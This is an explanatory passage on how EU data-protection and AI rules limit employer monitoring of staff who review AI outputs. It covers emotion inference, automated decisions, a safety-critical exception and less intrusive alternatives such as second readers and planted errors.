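Monitoring that falls outside the AI Act's ban must still comply with the GDPR, which covers any log that can be linked to an identifiable employee, whether or not the data is biometric. The employer needs a legal basis, and consent is usually a poor one because employees may feel unable to refuse. It must also explain the monitoring to employees, collect no more data than it needs and normally assess the risks before monitoring them systematically.

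A company that keeps a log to investigate an AI system's failures can't simply reuse it to rank the people who reviewed the outputs. The six-month retention rule in Article 26 doesn't authorize that reuse.

A 2022 case shows that regulators can act without classifying the data as biometric. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The authority said the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position.

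The GDPR also generally protects people from decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal, that a machine makes alone. A manager who confirms every flag without looking at the evidence would provide little safeguard.

People who review AI outputs through online work platforms have additional protection from an EU directive that member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this rule applies even when the data isn't biometric, so it would cover a platform that infers boredom from clicks.

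### Should safety-critical reviewers be an exception?

The case for monitoring is much stronger when a missed error could kill someone. A patient who receives ten times the right dose had no say in how carefully the doctor checked the AI's draft, and that patient's interest can outweigh a reviewer's wish not to be watched. Fatigue detection for pilots and drivers rests on the same reasoning. False alarms are also easier to justify when an error could be fatal. In the opening example, a second reader has to check just under six cases, on average, to find one disengaged review, which is less than twelve minutes of work if each check takes two minutes.

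Under the European Commission's guidelines, an employer may not measure employees' boredom unless poor concentration would pose a specific danger, for instance around dangerous machines or chemicals. A hospital could argue that checking drug doses is similar. The exception covers only life and health, so an insurer could not use it to protect its money. The employer must also keep the monitoring to what is strictly necessary, look for less intrusive alternatives and never use the data to assess performance.

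As those conditions show, the main weakness in the case for monitoring is that the alternatives are often better. A hospital could require two people to check every high-risk dose, shorten shifts or plant errors in a safe copy of the queue, all without guessing at anyone's mental state. If a missed error is serious enough to justify surveillance, it probably also justifies a second reader for every dangerous output.

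Monitoring is more useful when there is no time for a second reader, such as when one person watches an agent operate equipment and must stop it within seconds. But this person may press nothing for an hour, so an interaction log contains almost no evidence about their attention. An employer would need cameras or other sensors, which are more intrusive and come closer to violating the ban on emotion inference.

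If an organisation monitors safety-critical reviewers, it can limit the harm by sending alerts to the reviewer rather than the manager and by deleting the scores after the shift. Before relying on the alerts, it should test whether they work, for example by turning them on for a random half of shifts and comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch with and without them. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% would take roughly 290 planted errors in each half, or about six per reviewer in each half for a team of 50.
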